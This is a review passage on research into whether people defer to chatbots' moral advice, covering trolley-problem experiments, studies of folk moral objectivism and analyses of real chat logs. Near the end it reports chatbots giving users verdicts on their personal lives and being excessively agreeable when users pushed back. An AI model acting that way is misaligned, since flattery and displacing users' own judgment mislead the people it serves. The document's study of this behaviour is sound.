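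An invented example shows how the change can happen. A city council has to choose between capping rents and paying poorer tenants a housing allowance, and a resident asks a chatbot which policy is fairer. The chatbot replies that fairness is hard to define, but that it can say which policy scores higher on a fairness index. The index awards up to 100 points for equality, meaning how evenly housing costs fall on rich and poor, and up to 100 for liberty, meaning how free landlords and tenants are to agree their own terms. The rent cap scores 80 for equality and 40 for liberty. The allowance scores 60 and 70. If w is the weight given to equality, from 0 to 1, the totals are:

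rent cap = 80w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 40w
allowance = 60w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 10w

With equal weights (w = 0.5), the allowance wins by 65 to 60. If equality gets a weight of 0.7, the rent cap wins by 68 to 63. The two policies tie at 0.6.

Once someone has fixed the weight w, the new question has a correct answer, and two residents with opposite politics would calculate the same totals. But they could still disagree about fairness, because they disagree about what w should be. An equal weight looks neutral but is also a value judgment, as are other choices in the design of the index. It compares rich tenants with poor ones and ignores people still looking for a home, who might find fewer on offer under a rent cap. It also adds the two scores together, which assumes that enough equality can make up for any loss of liberty. A landlord who regards property as a basic right would reject that assumption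 whatever the totals were.

The participants who wanted a human to set rules, but had almost no preference between a human and an AI for enforcing them, might not notice which job the chatbot is doing. Calculating a score is like enforcing a rule, while choosing the index and its weights is like setting one. If the chatbot does both, a resident who trusts its arithmetic may also adopt its view of how much equality matters, without realising they have deferred to it on a question of values.

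An index can still be useful. If the council has publicly debated and voted on the weights, a machine that applies them is carrying out the council's decision. The chatbot could also tell the resident that the allowance comes out ahead unless equality counts for more than 60% of the total. That answer uses the same data and leaves the value judgment to the resident.

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, similarly distinguish disputes about means from disputes about ends. They argue that evidence could in principle settle whether a policy achieves an agreed goal, but arguably not whether it is defensible to end the life of a terminally ill person in pain. Their example of a dispute about means is whether low taxation is an efficient way to achieve a "just and productive society". Even this is an empirical question only for people who already agree on what makes a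 society just. Otherwise someone has to choose a measure of justice first, which raises the problem of w again.

### Moral claims that people treat as facts

The resident may think the question has a correct answer even without an index. Many people already regard some moral claims as true or false in much the same way as claims about geography, so they would hardly resist a machine's opinion on those claims on the grounds that they are subjective.

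Goodwin and Darley studied how objective people consider ethical statements to be. In their first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates classified 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste as true, false or an opinion. They then learned that someone else disagreed with them about five of the statements. They could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither of them was mistaken, or that they might be mistaken themselves. Goodwin and Darley counted people as most objectivist about a statement if they called it true or false and thought the person who disagreed was surely mistaken. Participants treated ethical statements as clearly more objective than statements about conventions and taste, and almost as objective as scientific facts.

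That average covers a wide range. Pölzler and Wright (2019) note in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* that most participants treated it as a fact that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is wrong, but not that research on embryonic stem cells is permissible. In later studies they review, the share of people who treated a moral statement as objective ranged from 5% to 85%, depending on the statement. They conclude that most people are objectivists about some moral issues and not about others.

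This is partly reassuring, because the stem cell question was contested and the bank robbery was not. If people see most contested questions as matters of opinion, resistance based on perceived subjectivity would apply where it is most needed. But the same question can seem factual to one person and a matter of opinion to another. People tend to see a moral claim as more objective when they strongly agree with it or believe that most of their society agrees. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) argue in *Folk Moral Objectivism* that people are objectivists about harmful actions that they consider unjust. In the debate on assisted dying, one side can see injustice in forcing a dying person to go on suffering, and the other in letting vulnerable people feel pressed to die. Each side may therefore think the question has an objectively correct answer.

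Some research suggests that objectivism is much rarer. When Pölzler and Wright offered people a wider choice of positions, 87% of responses to abstract questions and 92% of responses to concrete ones were not objectivist. However, these figures include the view that God's commands make acts right or wrong, which philosophers do not classify as objectivist. Someone who holds that view would probably not call assisted dying a matter of opinion.

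People can believe that a moral question has a true answer without trusting a machine to find it. Goodwin and Darley found that people who grounded their ethics in religion were more objectivist, but such people might look for the answer in scripture or ask a priest. "Objective" in these studies means true regardless of what anyone thinks, whereas Castelo and colleagues used the word for tasks that involve measurable facts. A person can be certain that cruelty is wrong without thinking that its wrongness can be measured. People with strong moral convictions may also reject a machine that contradicts them. People may be most likely to defer to a machine when they believe there is a correct answer, don't know what it is and think the machine could work it out.

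A chatbot could encourage that belief without using any numbers. In experiments, people saw a moral claim as more objective when they learned that others agreed with it, an effect Beebe also describes in his account of Goodwin and Darley's later work. A chatbot that tells users "most ethicists agree", or gives millions of people the same answer, might therefore make a contested question seem more settled than it is. On moral questions, this could make a task seem objective more effectively than praising quantitative analysis would.

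### Framing that encourages caution

It is unclear from the stock-index experiment whether describing a task as subjective can also make people more careful. People relied on the less humanlike algorithm only about half as much when the task was described as subjective as when it was described as objective. But Castelo and colleagues didn't test a neutral description, so the objective description may have raised reliance without the subjective one lowering it. The difference also nearly vanished when algorithms seemed more humanlike, so warning people that a task is subjective may have little effect when they are using a chatbot that can discuss feelings fluently.

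Emphasising disagreement might also lower resistance. Pölzler and Wright describe experiments by Sarkissian and colleagues in which people gave fewer objectivist answers when the two sides of a moral dispute came from different cultures. A chatbot could, for example, mention that thoughtful people in other countries have reached different conclusions on assisted dying. However, Sousa and colleagues argue that participants may have misunderstood the experiments.

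Telling people that a moral question is "just a matter of opinion" could also do harm. Pölzler and Wright review experiments in which people prompted to think of morality as objective were less likely to cheat and more likely to give to charity than people prompted to think of it as subjective. It is uncertain how well these attempts to change people's views would replicate, but a warning that made users care less about finding a good answer would protect their values poorly. Calling moral questions a matter of opinion would also take sides in a philosophical dispute, since many philosophers think they have correct answers.

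A more accurate warning would identify the value judgment without saying whether it is subjective or objective. On the rent question, the chatbot could say that its figures for housing costs come from public records, but that the choice between the policies depends on how much equality matters compared with liberty. The resident could then rely on the figures and decide how much weight to give each value. None of these experiments tested whether people would do that or ask the chatbot to suggest sensible weights.

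## Whether people follow machine advice on moral questions

Chatbots will usually answer a question such as how much equality should count in housing policy. Their answers can shift people's views even when those people think machines should have no authority over moral decisions. Since late 2022, researchers have been able to test this with text from real chatbots. In most of their experiments, moral advice influenced people about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human.

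### Contradictory advice about a runaway trolley

The best-known early result comes from *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It gave arguments for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. They kept three answers on each side and showed them to participants as advice a week later.

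Each participant considered one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger in front of it. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger. Before giving their own judgment, participants read one of ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

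In both versions and under both labels, people found the sacrifice more acceptable after an argument for it than after an argument against it. In the bridge version, the advice changed which answer the majority gave. The label had no detectable effect on the advice's influence in the switch version (p = 0.62). In the bridge version, advice labeled as ChatGPT's may have had somewhat less influence than advice labeled as the moral advisor's, but the difference just missed significance (p = 0.054).

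Krügel and colleagues then asked participants what they would have thought without the advice, and 80% said they would have given the same judgment. Many of them must have been wrong. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so without it the groups would have held much the same views on average, and accurate answers would have matched across groups. Instead, the answers still followed the advice, and in three of the four comparisons the gap between groups was no smaller than in their actual judgments. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have given the same judgment without advice.

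Two features of the experiment make the size of the effect uncertain. It had no group without advice, so it measured the difference between people given opposite recommendations but not how far either recommendation moved them. The analysis also covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants (41%) who could later identify both their adviser and its recommendation. Krügel and colleagues registered this rule in advance, so they could not have chosen it to suit the results, but it could still exaggerate the effect. Someone might read advice against pushing the stranger, decide that pushing is right, and later misremember the advice as agreeing with them. The analysis would exclude that person but keep people who followed the advice.

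Krügel and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that ChatGPT "corrupts" moral judgment because people adopted a position that the chatbot had taken more or less at random. Anyone who hears only one side of a difficult question is likely to lean towards it. A person who heard a good prosecutor one day and a good defence lawyer the next might lean first one way and then the other without being corrupt or foolish. The danger is that a user normally sees one answer and doesn't know that the same question, worded differently, would have produced the opposite one. Asking the chatbot for alternative arguments, as Krügel and colleagues suggest, would help.

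### Later tests of the same effect

In a Japanese experiment reported in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) added the missing comparison group by first asking 111 people for their judgments without advice. Of these, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. A few weeks later, 1,814 other people each faced one of four decisions after reading advice that GPT-4 wrote and Ikeda attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. Two were the trolley dilemmas, and the others were whether to take ¥90,000 now or ¥100,000 in a year, and whether to choose a male surgeon with 20 years of experience or a female surgeon with 30 for an operation.

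Ikeda measured how strongly people's answers depended on their advice group, using Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1.

| Decision | Strength of the relationship (V) | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the stranger | 0.09 | Easily (p = 0.31) |
| Money now or later | 0.20 | No |
| Diverting the trolley | 0.26 | No |
| Choosing a surgeon | 0.35 | No |

Advice influenced judgments about the switch dilemma more than the choice about money, so people did not resist advice simply because a question was moral. The experiment found no clear effect on judgments about pushing the stranger off the bridge, and Ikeda suggests that judgments based on strong negative emotions are harder to shift. The bridge result conflicts with the earlier American one, in which advice reversed the majority view. The Japanese experiment could have missed a small effect on the bridge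 judgments, but it would almost certainly have detected one as large as the effect on the switch judgments. The way Krügel and colleagues selected participants for analysis may partly explain the disagreement, as may differences in culture and in the advice itself.

Ikeda also asked participants how much they trusted AI, but their answers did not predict how much its advice influenced them. Participants who worried more about making wrong decisions followed advice more, whether it came from ChatGPT or from experts. This fits Hüholt and Szech's finding that people who struggled to choose between the two charities were more likely to hand the choice to someone or something else.

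In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used six moral dilemmas that someone might really bring to a chatbot. In one, a person has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. For each dilemma, GPT-4o wrote four sentences in favour of the selfish option and four in favour of the generous one. The 189 British participants in the first study read advice for only one side, believing that it came either from GPT-4o or from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They then indicated on a 100-point slider what the person should do.

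Selfish advice moved answers about 13 points towards the selfish option, compared with generous advice. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a philosopher made no significant difference to this effect (p = 0.70), although with so few participants the study could not rule out a difference of around ten points. Yet the same participants, reading the same text, rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, compared with 51.1 for the AI). They also rated him as more trustworthy, but only when his advice was generous.

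### When people think a machine wrote the argument

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, published in August 2026) reports a "systematic anti-AI bias", which is puzzling if labels hardly matter. The study used a version of the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine's writing from a human's. The researchers, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, collected verdicts and short justifications for 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas like the switch or "personal" ones like the bridge.

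Another 230 people read about 45 of these responses each. For each response, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it, with a small bonus for guessing correctly, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and the justification. They guessed correctly 64% and 71% of the time in the two original sets of responses. Garcia and colleagues compared agreement both by who had written each response and by who the reader thought had written it. The numbers in brackets are Cohen's d, the size of each difference in standard deviations.

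| Type of scenario | By true author, readers agreed more with | By supposed author, readers agreed more with |
|---|---|---|
| Not moral | Humans (0.58) | Responses they thought were human (0.67) |
| Impersonal moral | Neither, reliably (0.19) | Responses they thought were human (0.31) |
| Personal moral | AI (0.49) | Responses they thought were human (0.50) |

Readers had no overall preference for responses written by humans, and on the hardest dilemmas they preferred the AI's. But whatever the scenario, they agreed less with responses they believed came from an AI. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as favouritism towards one's own group. They suggest that people either deny that a machine could have produced an argument they like, or reject an argument because they suspect a machine produced it.

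Only the second of these would count as resistance to AI advice, and the experiment cannot distinguish them because it did not assign readers' beliefs about the source. Readers formed their own, and may have based them partly on whether they agreed with the response. Suppose a reader agrees with 60 of 100 responses, and guesses "human" for 60% of those and 40% of the rest. The reader then agrees with 36 of the 52 responses they guessed were human (69%) and 24 of the 48 they guessed were AI (50%). That is a gap of 19 percentage points, although in this invented case believing that a machine wrote a response never made the reader less likely to agree with it.

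The wording of the responses gives some support to this explanation. Readers tended to disagree with responses that used words such as "lives" and "save", which are common when people weigh costs and benefits, and in one set of responses they also took these words as a sign of AI authorship. Yet the models were no more utilitarian than the humans, and the newer one was less so on personal dilemmas. Readers may have expected machines to count lives, as Myers and Everett's participants did, and so attributed arguments they disliked to a machine.

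Studies that randomly assign the label avoid this problem, so they are better evidence about what an AI label does. Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues both did this and found that the advice was about equally influential under either label. The two models in the Turing test were also already old when the data were collected in early 2024. For the newer one, the apparent bias against supposed AI authors on personal dilemmas was small and not significant (d = 0.11, compared with 0.84 for the older model).

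### Admiring the advice

Several studies suggest that people rate a chatbot's moral reasoning highly when they don't know its source. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 as better than those by university students. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used a much higher standard, comparing advice from GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah's replies in "The Ethicist". According to Landes and colleagues' summary, participants rated the AI's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct.

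These ratings measure only perceived expertise. Meincke and colleagues point out that the people in these studies had no special knowledge of ethics and might have missed subtle flaws. They also note that some of the columns Dillion and colleagues used may have appeared before GPT-4o's training ended, so the model could have learned from Appiah's own replies. In their pilot study, which avoided that problem, academics and clergy did not reliably prefer either source.

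*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, offers another possible explanation, which is that the AI's answers seemed better because of how they were written. Garcia and colleagues' moral Turing test provides a partial check. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's justifications to be shorter and simpler, with a few spelling mistakes, while keeping their meaning. Readers found the rewritten versions harder to identify as AI and no longer preferred the AI's responses on personal dilemmas. This suggests that polish explained some of the earlier preference, although shortening a justification to 120 characters probably also removes some of its substance.

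People can think poorly of an AI and still value its advice. Böhm and colleagues (2023), cited by Garcia and colleagues, found that people considered AI authors less competent than human ones but valued their advice no less. Landes and colleagues found the same pattern. Their participants rated the advice equally good whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human, and the AI label lowered only their ratings of the adviser's reliability and trustworthiness.

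### Does it help if the machine gives reasons?

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to make simple judgments after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer, and many went along with the group. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to moral dilemmas. The 165 participants, in Russia, considered 18 variations on the trolley problem. One group answered without outside influence. Another joined a video call with six actors who posed as fellow participants and gave scripted answers. A third heard an "AI" state its answer instead, and a fourth heard an "AI" that added one or two sentences of justification, such as an appeal to saving more lives.

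On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers contradicted what the researchers considered the accepted moral view. Participants answered aloud and then filled in a form on their own.

| Source of the scripted answers | Conformity index (lower is supposed to mean more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from written ones |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
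| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons can move moral judgments about as much as a unanimous group of people can, while an AI that gives only its answers moves them less. People who disagreed with the group often said one thing aloud and wrote another, presumably to avoid standing out. Almost nobody did this with the AI. One participant said that "a crowd might judge me", whereas the AI could do nothing to them. So if the AI with reasons did influence people, it did not do so through embarrassment, and they gave the same answer in private.

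Whether it did influence them is harder to establish, because the paper's description of the index contradicts itself. The index measures how far a participant's answers were from "predicted" answers, which the paper says came from the group that answered without any influence. But someone who stays close to that group's answers has not conformed to anything. Read literally, the numbers would mean that the AI without reasons had the most influence and the six people the least. The conclusion makes sense only if the researchers measured the distance from the scripted answers, or if the scripted answers matched the predicted ones, which the paper says they did not.

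The paper is also unclear about which moral view the script opposed, and therefore about which answers counted as conforming. It calls the scripted answers deontological, meaning that they put rules such as "do not kill" ahead of consequences. But it also describes Russian moral culture as mainly deontological and says that the AI's reasons pushed people away from it, towards utilitarian answers. The sample justification about preserving more lives is utilitarian, and one participant complained of a "soulless machine" that calculates how many people to save.

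Other weaknesses would remain even if the researchers cleared this up. Each group had only about 41 people. The difference between the six people and the AI with reasons was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.4. That is nearly the whole difference between the six people and the AI without reasons, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two influences were equal. The researchers also do not report whether the index used spoken or written answers, which matters because more than half of the spoken answers in one group were insincere. Finally, the study compared six people who gave no reasons with one AI that did, so it cannot show how much influence one person giving the same reasons would have had.

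The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice that an assistant played on cue. People who associate such a voice with older, cruder machines may have dismissed its unexplained answers more readily than they would a current chatbot's. Because every question was a moral dilemma, the experiment can't show whether people resist unexplained answers more on moral questions than on others.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked whether people choose an adviser for its conclusions or for the values behind them. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, first completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers that the researchers had matched to those values.

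One dilemma is whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who values caring for others above achievement, the advisers would reply as follows:

- The first recommends the party, because being there shows that you care about your friend.
- Another also recommends the party, but because it will show competence and strengthen your reputation.
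- The last recommends staying at home, because caring for a friend over the years means not exhausting yourself.

Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40% of choices, they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite option. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative view if it starts from what they care about.

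People may simply have picked an adviser whose recommendation they agreed with, which would fit the numbers almost perfectly. The result is therefore weak evidence for the more encouraging interpretation, that people want more from a chatbot than agreement. The researchers never asked participants what they themselves would do, and inferred it from the questionnaire. Someone who cares deeply about friends may still think that this particular presentation matters more. Suppose the questionnaire predicted people's views correctly 60% of the time. That 60% would agree with two of the advisers and split evenly between them, while the other 40% would agree with only one. The result would be 40%, 30% and 30%, even if nobody paid any attention to the reasons.

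The study could have tested this by adding a fourth adviser who recommended the opposite option for reasons the participant does not share. The comparison it does allow is between the two advisers who recommended the same, value-favoured option. Whether their reasons matched the participant's values made no detectable difference, which suggests that the reasons were not what mattered.

Park and colleagues measured which adviser people would consult, not whether the advice changed anyone's mind. They found that people with a clearer ranking of their values were more likely to do without AI advice. When participants considered new tasks, such as how to respond to a conflict with someone close, the third with the weakest priorities declined to consult any adviser 5% of the time, compared with 17% for the third with the strongest priorities. This result was exploratory, but it fits Ikeda's finding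 about anxious decision-makers, and the people least sure what they think seem to be the most open to advice.

### Deference or persuasion

In most of these experiments the advice came with an argument, so the people who changed their judgments may have done so because they found the argument convincing. Landes and colleagues tested this by looking for two signs of deference. People who defer to an adviser should be influenced more by a good adviser than by a bad one, and they should follow a recommendation about as readily without reasons as with them.

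They looked for the first sign in their second study. The 490 participants gave their opinion on a dilemma and then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with problems of their own choosing. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give half of them useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily sessions of interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the quality of the useless advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful advice. They then saw sensible advice on the original dilemma that appeared to come from AdviceAI but was really the text from the first study.

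The advice moved people's answers in the direction it recommended, and its influence did not depend on whether the chatbot had made sense earlier. On its own, this looks like persuasion, because people who follow moral advice from a chatbot they have just seen talk nonsense are presumably responding to the advice itself.

The third study complicates that conclusion. In it, AdviceAI gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendations. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, although absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the chatbot one answer at a time, accepting whatever seems good enough. Krügel and colleagues mention similar evidence from their earlier work, in which people readily followed a machine's unexplained ethical recommendations despite warning signs about the machine.

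Venerina and colleagues found the opposite. Their AI apparently had more influence when it gave reasons. If both results are right, the kind of recommendation may explain the difference. A reasonable person might keep a promise to an uncle or might take an extra $100, so a recommendation without reasons can be enough to sway them. A recommendation that contradicts what most people think about killing needs more support. Undecided people facing a contested value question, where each side has respectable arguments, would be closer to the promise example.

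People who follow a bare recommendation may still not be deferring to it, because they may supply the reasons themselves. Reading "keep the promise" may be enough to make them think of the uncle's disappointment, in which case GPT-4o's four sentences would add little. An experiment can separate this from deference by including a recommendation that participants know is random, which draws their attention to one option without giving them anyone's judgment to rely on.

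One example is an office worker who has discovered a colleague's padded expenses. Researchers could randomly divide people facing this dilemma into five groups. The percentages are invented.

| What people see before they decide | Choose to report the colleague |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| "Report it", openly drawn at random | 44% |
| "Report it", from an AI, without reasons | 52% |
| The AI's reasons, with no recommendation and no source | 49% |
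| The AI's recommendation with its reasons | 56% |

The random suggestion raises reporting by 4 percentage points by drawing attention to that option. The AI's bare recommendation raises it by a further 8, which is the best estimate of deference, though some of that increase may come from people who thought harder because they took the suggestion seriously. The reasons on their own raise reporting by 9 points, and this effect is persuasion, since readers don't know who wrote them. The complete advice raises reporting by 16 points, less than the sum of the parts, because some people would have followed either the recommendation or the reasons alone.

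Researchers could then run the same groups with a human adviser, and with a factual question of similar difficulty, to see whether people defer less to machines than to humans, or less on moral questions than on factual ones.

The contradictory answers that ChatGPT gave in 2022 suggest a further test of whether people defer to its judgment or are persuaded by its arguments. After people have decided, researchers could tell them that the chatbot recommends the opposite to half of its users. Anyone who had relied on its judgment would have good reason to reconsider. Someone persuaded by the argument that honest staff end up paying for the fraud would have much less reason to, because the argument is as good as it was before. Researchers could also present a new case, since only people who had been persuaded would have an argument to apply to it.

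## What people ask AI in everyday life

In most experiments on moral advice, researchers gave participants advice they had not asked for. In everyday life, people who object to machine judgment can choose not to ask for it. If resistance were strong and widespread, people would seldom ask chatbots for moral verdicts. Researchers can test this with records of real conversations, although the records show much more about what people ask than about what they do with the answers.

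### Asking for a judgment or for help in forming one

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) sorted real messages to chatbots by how much of the thinking the user handed over. They use the term "oracle" use for requests for a judgment, such as "Was my manager unfair?" A user who asks what makes criticism fair or unfair is instead seeking help in forming a judgment.

They apply the distinction to four tasks. The table illustrates each task with the office worker who has found a colleague's padded expenses, and gives the share of real requests in two public collections of messages that were oracle requests.

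| Task | Oracle request | Request for help | Oracle share, WildChat | Oracle share, ThoughtTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Why did she do it?" | "What might lead someone to do this?" | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Making a normative judgment | "Would reporting her be disloyal?" | "How might each side see it?" | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Choosing an action | "Should I report her?" | "What are my options?" | 44% | 45% |
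| Writing something | "Write the email to my boss." | "Make my draft clearer." | 56% | 52% |

Cheng and colleagues used 60,376 English prompts with some personal or subjective element from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT from February 2023 to May 2024. ThoughtTrace contains 8,526 prompts to various models from 1,058 people, collected in 2026. A language model classified the prompts, and two human annotators checked a sample. Only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts fitted one of the four tasks, and the table shows percentages of those prompts only.

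When people asked a chatbot a normative question, they nearly always asked for a verdict, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reluctance to let machines judge. But the wording of a question is weak evidence of what the person wants. People usually ask a friend "Am I being unreasonable?" rather than which perspectives exist on their behaviour, and they may be hoping for reassurance or an argument. Asking a chatbot the same question doesn't show that they plan to adopt its answer.

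Cheng and colleagues do not report a separate rate for moral questions. The 90% figure is for their category of normative judgment, which includes questions about whether something is appropriate but also predictions, such as whether a relationship will improve. A plainly moral question like "Should I report her?" instead counts as choosing an action, a category in which slightly under half of requests were oracle requests.

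### How common moral questions are

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 639,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026, each with a different user. In roughly 6% of them, people wanted guidance on what to do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76% of that guidance. Ethics was a separate category outside the top four, so it made up at most 11% of the guidance, or about 7 in every 1,000 conversations overall.

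The true number of moral questions is probably higher, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its main topic. A question about whether it was wrong to read a partner's messages would probably count as relationships. Anthropic also excluded general requests for opinions, such as whether assisted dying should be legal, from the guidance conversations, so the analysis can't show how often people ask Claude contested value questions about public policy.

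In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the AI might be replacing users' own perceptions, values or choices. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. In 7,883 conversations, about 0.5%, they found a moderate or severe risk that the AI's values would override the user's. In a moderate case, a user might regularly ask the AI whether they are a good person. In a severe case, a user might say that they trust only the AI's ethical guidance. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 was severe. But at the combined rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure, would have about 500,000 moderate or severe cases daily.

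Users in these conversations mostly wanted verdicts on people they knew or on their own behaviour. Claude often gave them, calling a partner "toxic" or telling the user to leave, and users rarely pushed back. The lack of pushback is weak evidence about users in general, because Sharma and colleagues selected conversations that showed signs of users handing over their judgment. In Anthropic's broader sample, people pushed back in 21% of guidance conversations about relationships and in 15% on average across other subjects.

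Claude was excessively agreeable in 18% of the conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% of those where they didn't. A user who resists a chatbot's verdict may therefore just get one they like better. They would not be deferring to the machine, but they might come away more confident in their original view than they should be.

### What users think they are doing

Public collections may not reflect private use, so Cheng and colleagues also asked people to donate their chat histories. Fifty-two people in the United States contributed 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The researchers received only a language model's labels for the messages, not the conversations.

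Before seeing the results, participants said how they had used AI, and they tended to under-report using it as an oracle, such as by asking it to decide for them. When an oracle role was among a person's three most common uses, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for roles in which the AI only helped. Participants as a group ranked help with forming a judgment as their second most common use, but in their histories it was second to last, and asking the AI to decide was the most common. Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their own most frequent use.

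Some of the mismatch may be because participants understood the categories differently from how the classifier applied them, although 92% agreed that the report on their use was accurate. If people misremember their habits this badly, surveys that ask whether they let AI make judgments for them will probably underestimate how many do.

Many participants disliked what they saw. In their comments, 35 of the 52 expressed surprise, and one "felt a little gross" about having asked the AI what to do so often. Nineteen said they intended to make fewer oracle requests, though Cheng and colleagues did not check whether they did. Twenty-five thought they used AI about the right amount, while 23 thought they used it too much. Asked how an AI should answer subjective personal questions, 22 leaned towards being helped to reach their own conclusion, six leaned towards being told what to do, and 24 wanted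 an equal balance.

People may prefer more directive answers when they can compare actual responses. Cheng and colleagues showed another 198 people pairs of responses, one that supplied a judgment or decision and one that left more of the thinking to the user. Participants chose the less directive response 46% of the time, or 53% when asked to imagine that they wanted to work the matter out for themselves. The preference for directive answers was small, and quality could explain it, because the training that made responses less directive also lowered their scores on an automated quality measure. Still, Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in feedback from real users, who gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations in which the AI risked displacing their judgment.

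Whether oracle use is increasing depends on how one counts it. It rose from 7.3% of all donated messages in the earliest three months to 13.0% in the latest, but the earliest period contains just 82 messages from three people. When Cheng and colleagues compared each person's use with their own earlier use, the share of oracle requests among all messages did not reliably change. Within that total, people asked the AI to write things less often and to judge things more often. Between September 2024 and August 2026, the odds that a message asked for a judgment roughly doubled each year, both for work and for relationships. This is fairly good evidence that these 52 people became more willing to ask for judgments, but it doesn't show whether their attitudes had changed or the chatbots had become better at answering.

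### Asking a machine and asking a person

If people resist machine judgment, they should be more willing to ask another person for a verdict than to ask an AI. In August 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested this with 520 Americans, who each discussed a personal decision, such as whether to confront a friend or accept a job. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to another participant, but everyone talked to one of three recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro).

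Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to a partner labelled as AI and 11.1% of messages to a partner labelled as human, the opposite of the pattern expected if people resisted machine judgment. The label may not have caused the whole difference, because the models posing as people had instructions to behave like study participants, and their replies may have prompted fewer such requests. The gap was already present in participants' second messages, after a single reply.

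Manners could also explain it, since asking a stranger to make a decision for you is awkward, and people are less likely to worry about imposing on a chatbot. When the 52 donors explained why they took personal questions to AI, 81% said it was available when they needed it, 65% that it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% that it felt less judgmental. The psychologist Sumaya Laher, quoted in Wits University's *Trust*, says people also see chatbots as anonymous and as sources of objective information. When people rate who should make moral decisions, they count a machine's lack of a human mind against it, but that lack may also make the machine easier to confide in.

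Despite the extra requests, the partner labelled as AI was no more influential. Participants said which way they were leaning before and after the conversation, and their answers moved by about the same amount whether they thought their partner was a human (1.06 points) or an AI (1.03). This matches the laboratory finding that labelling the source of moral advice usually makes little difference to how much it influences people. However, people who made at least one oracle request moved further (1.16 points) than people who made none (0.89). The verdicts may have swayed them, or people who were less sure may have been both more likely to ask and easier to sway.

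A chatbot's behaviour also affects what people ask. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed 95,405 messages from 1,015 Americans whom other researchers had randomly assigned to a flattering, challenging or balanced chatbot for three weeks. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Apparently people ask for verdicts slightly more often when a chatbot takes sides, even against them. The difference was about one extra request per 100 messages, and it did not reliably grow over the three weeks.

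### Whether people act on the advice

Prompts cannot show whether people followed the answers they received. The best evidence on that comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The trial recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents and randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants chose health, work or relationships as the topic. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of them reported following the AI's advice.

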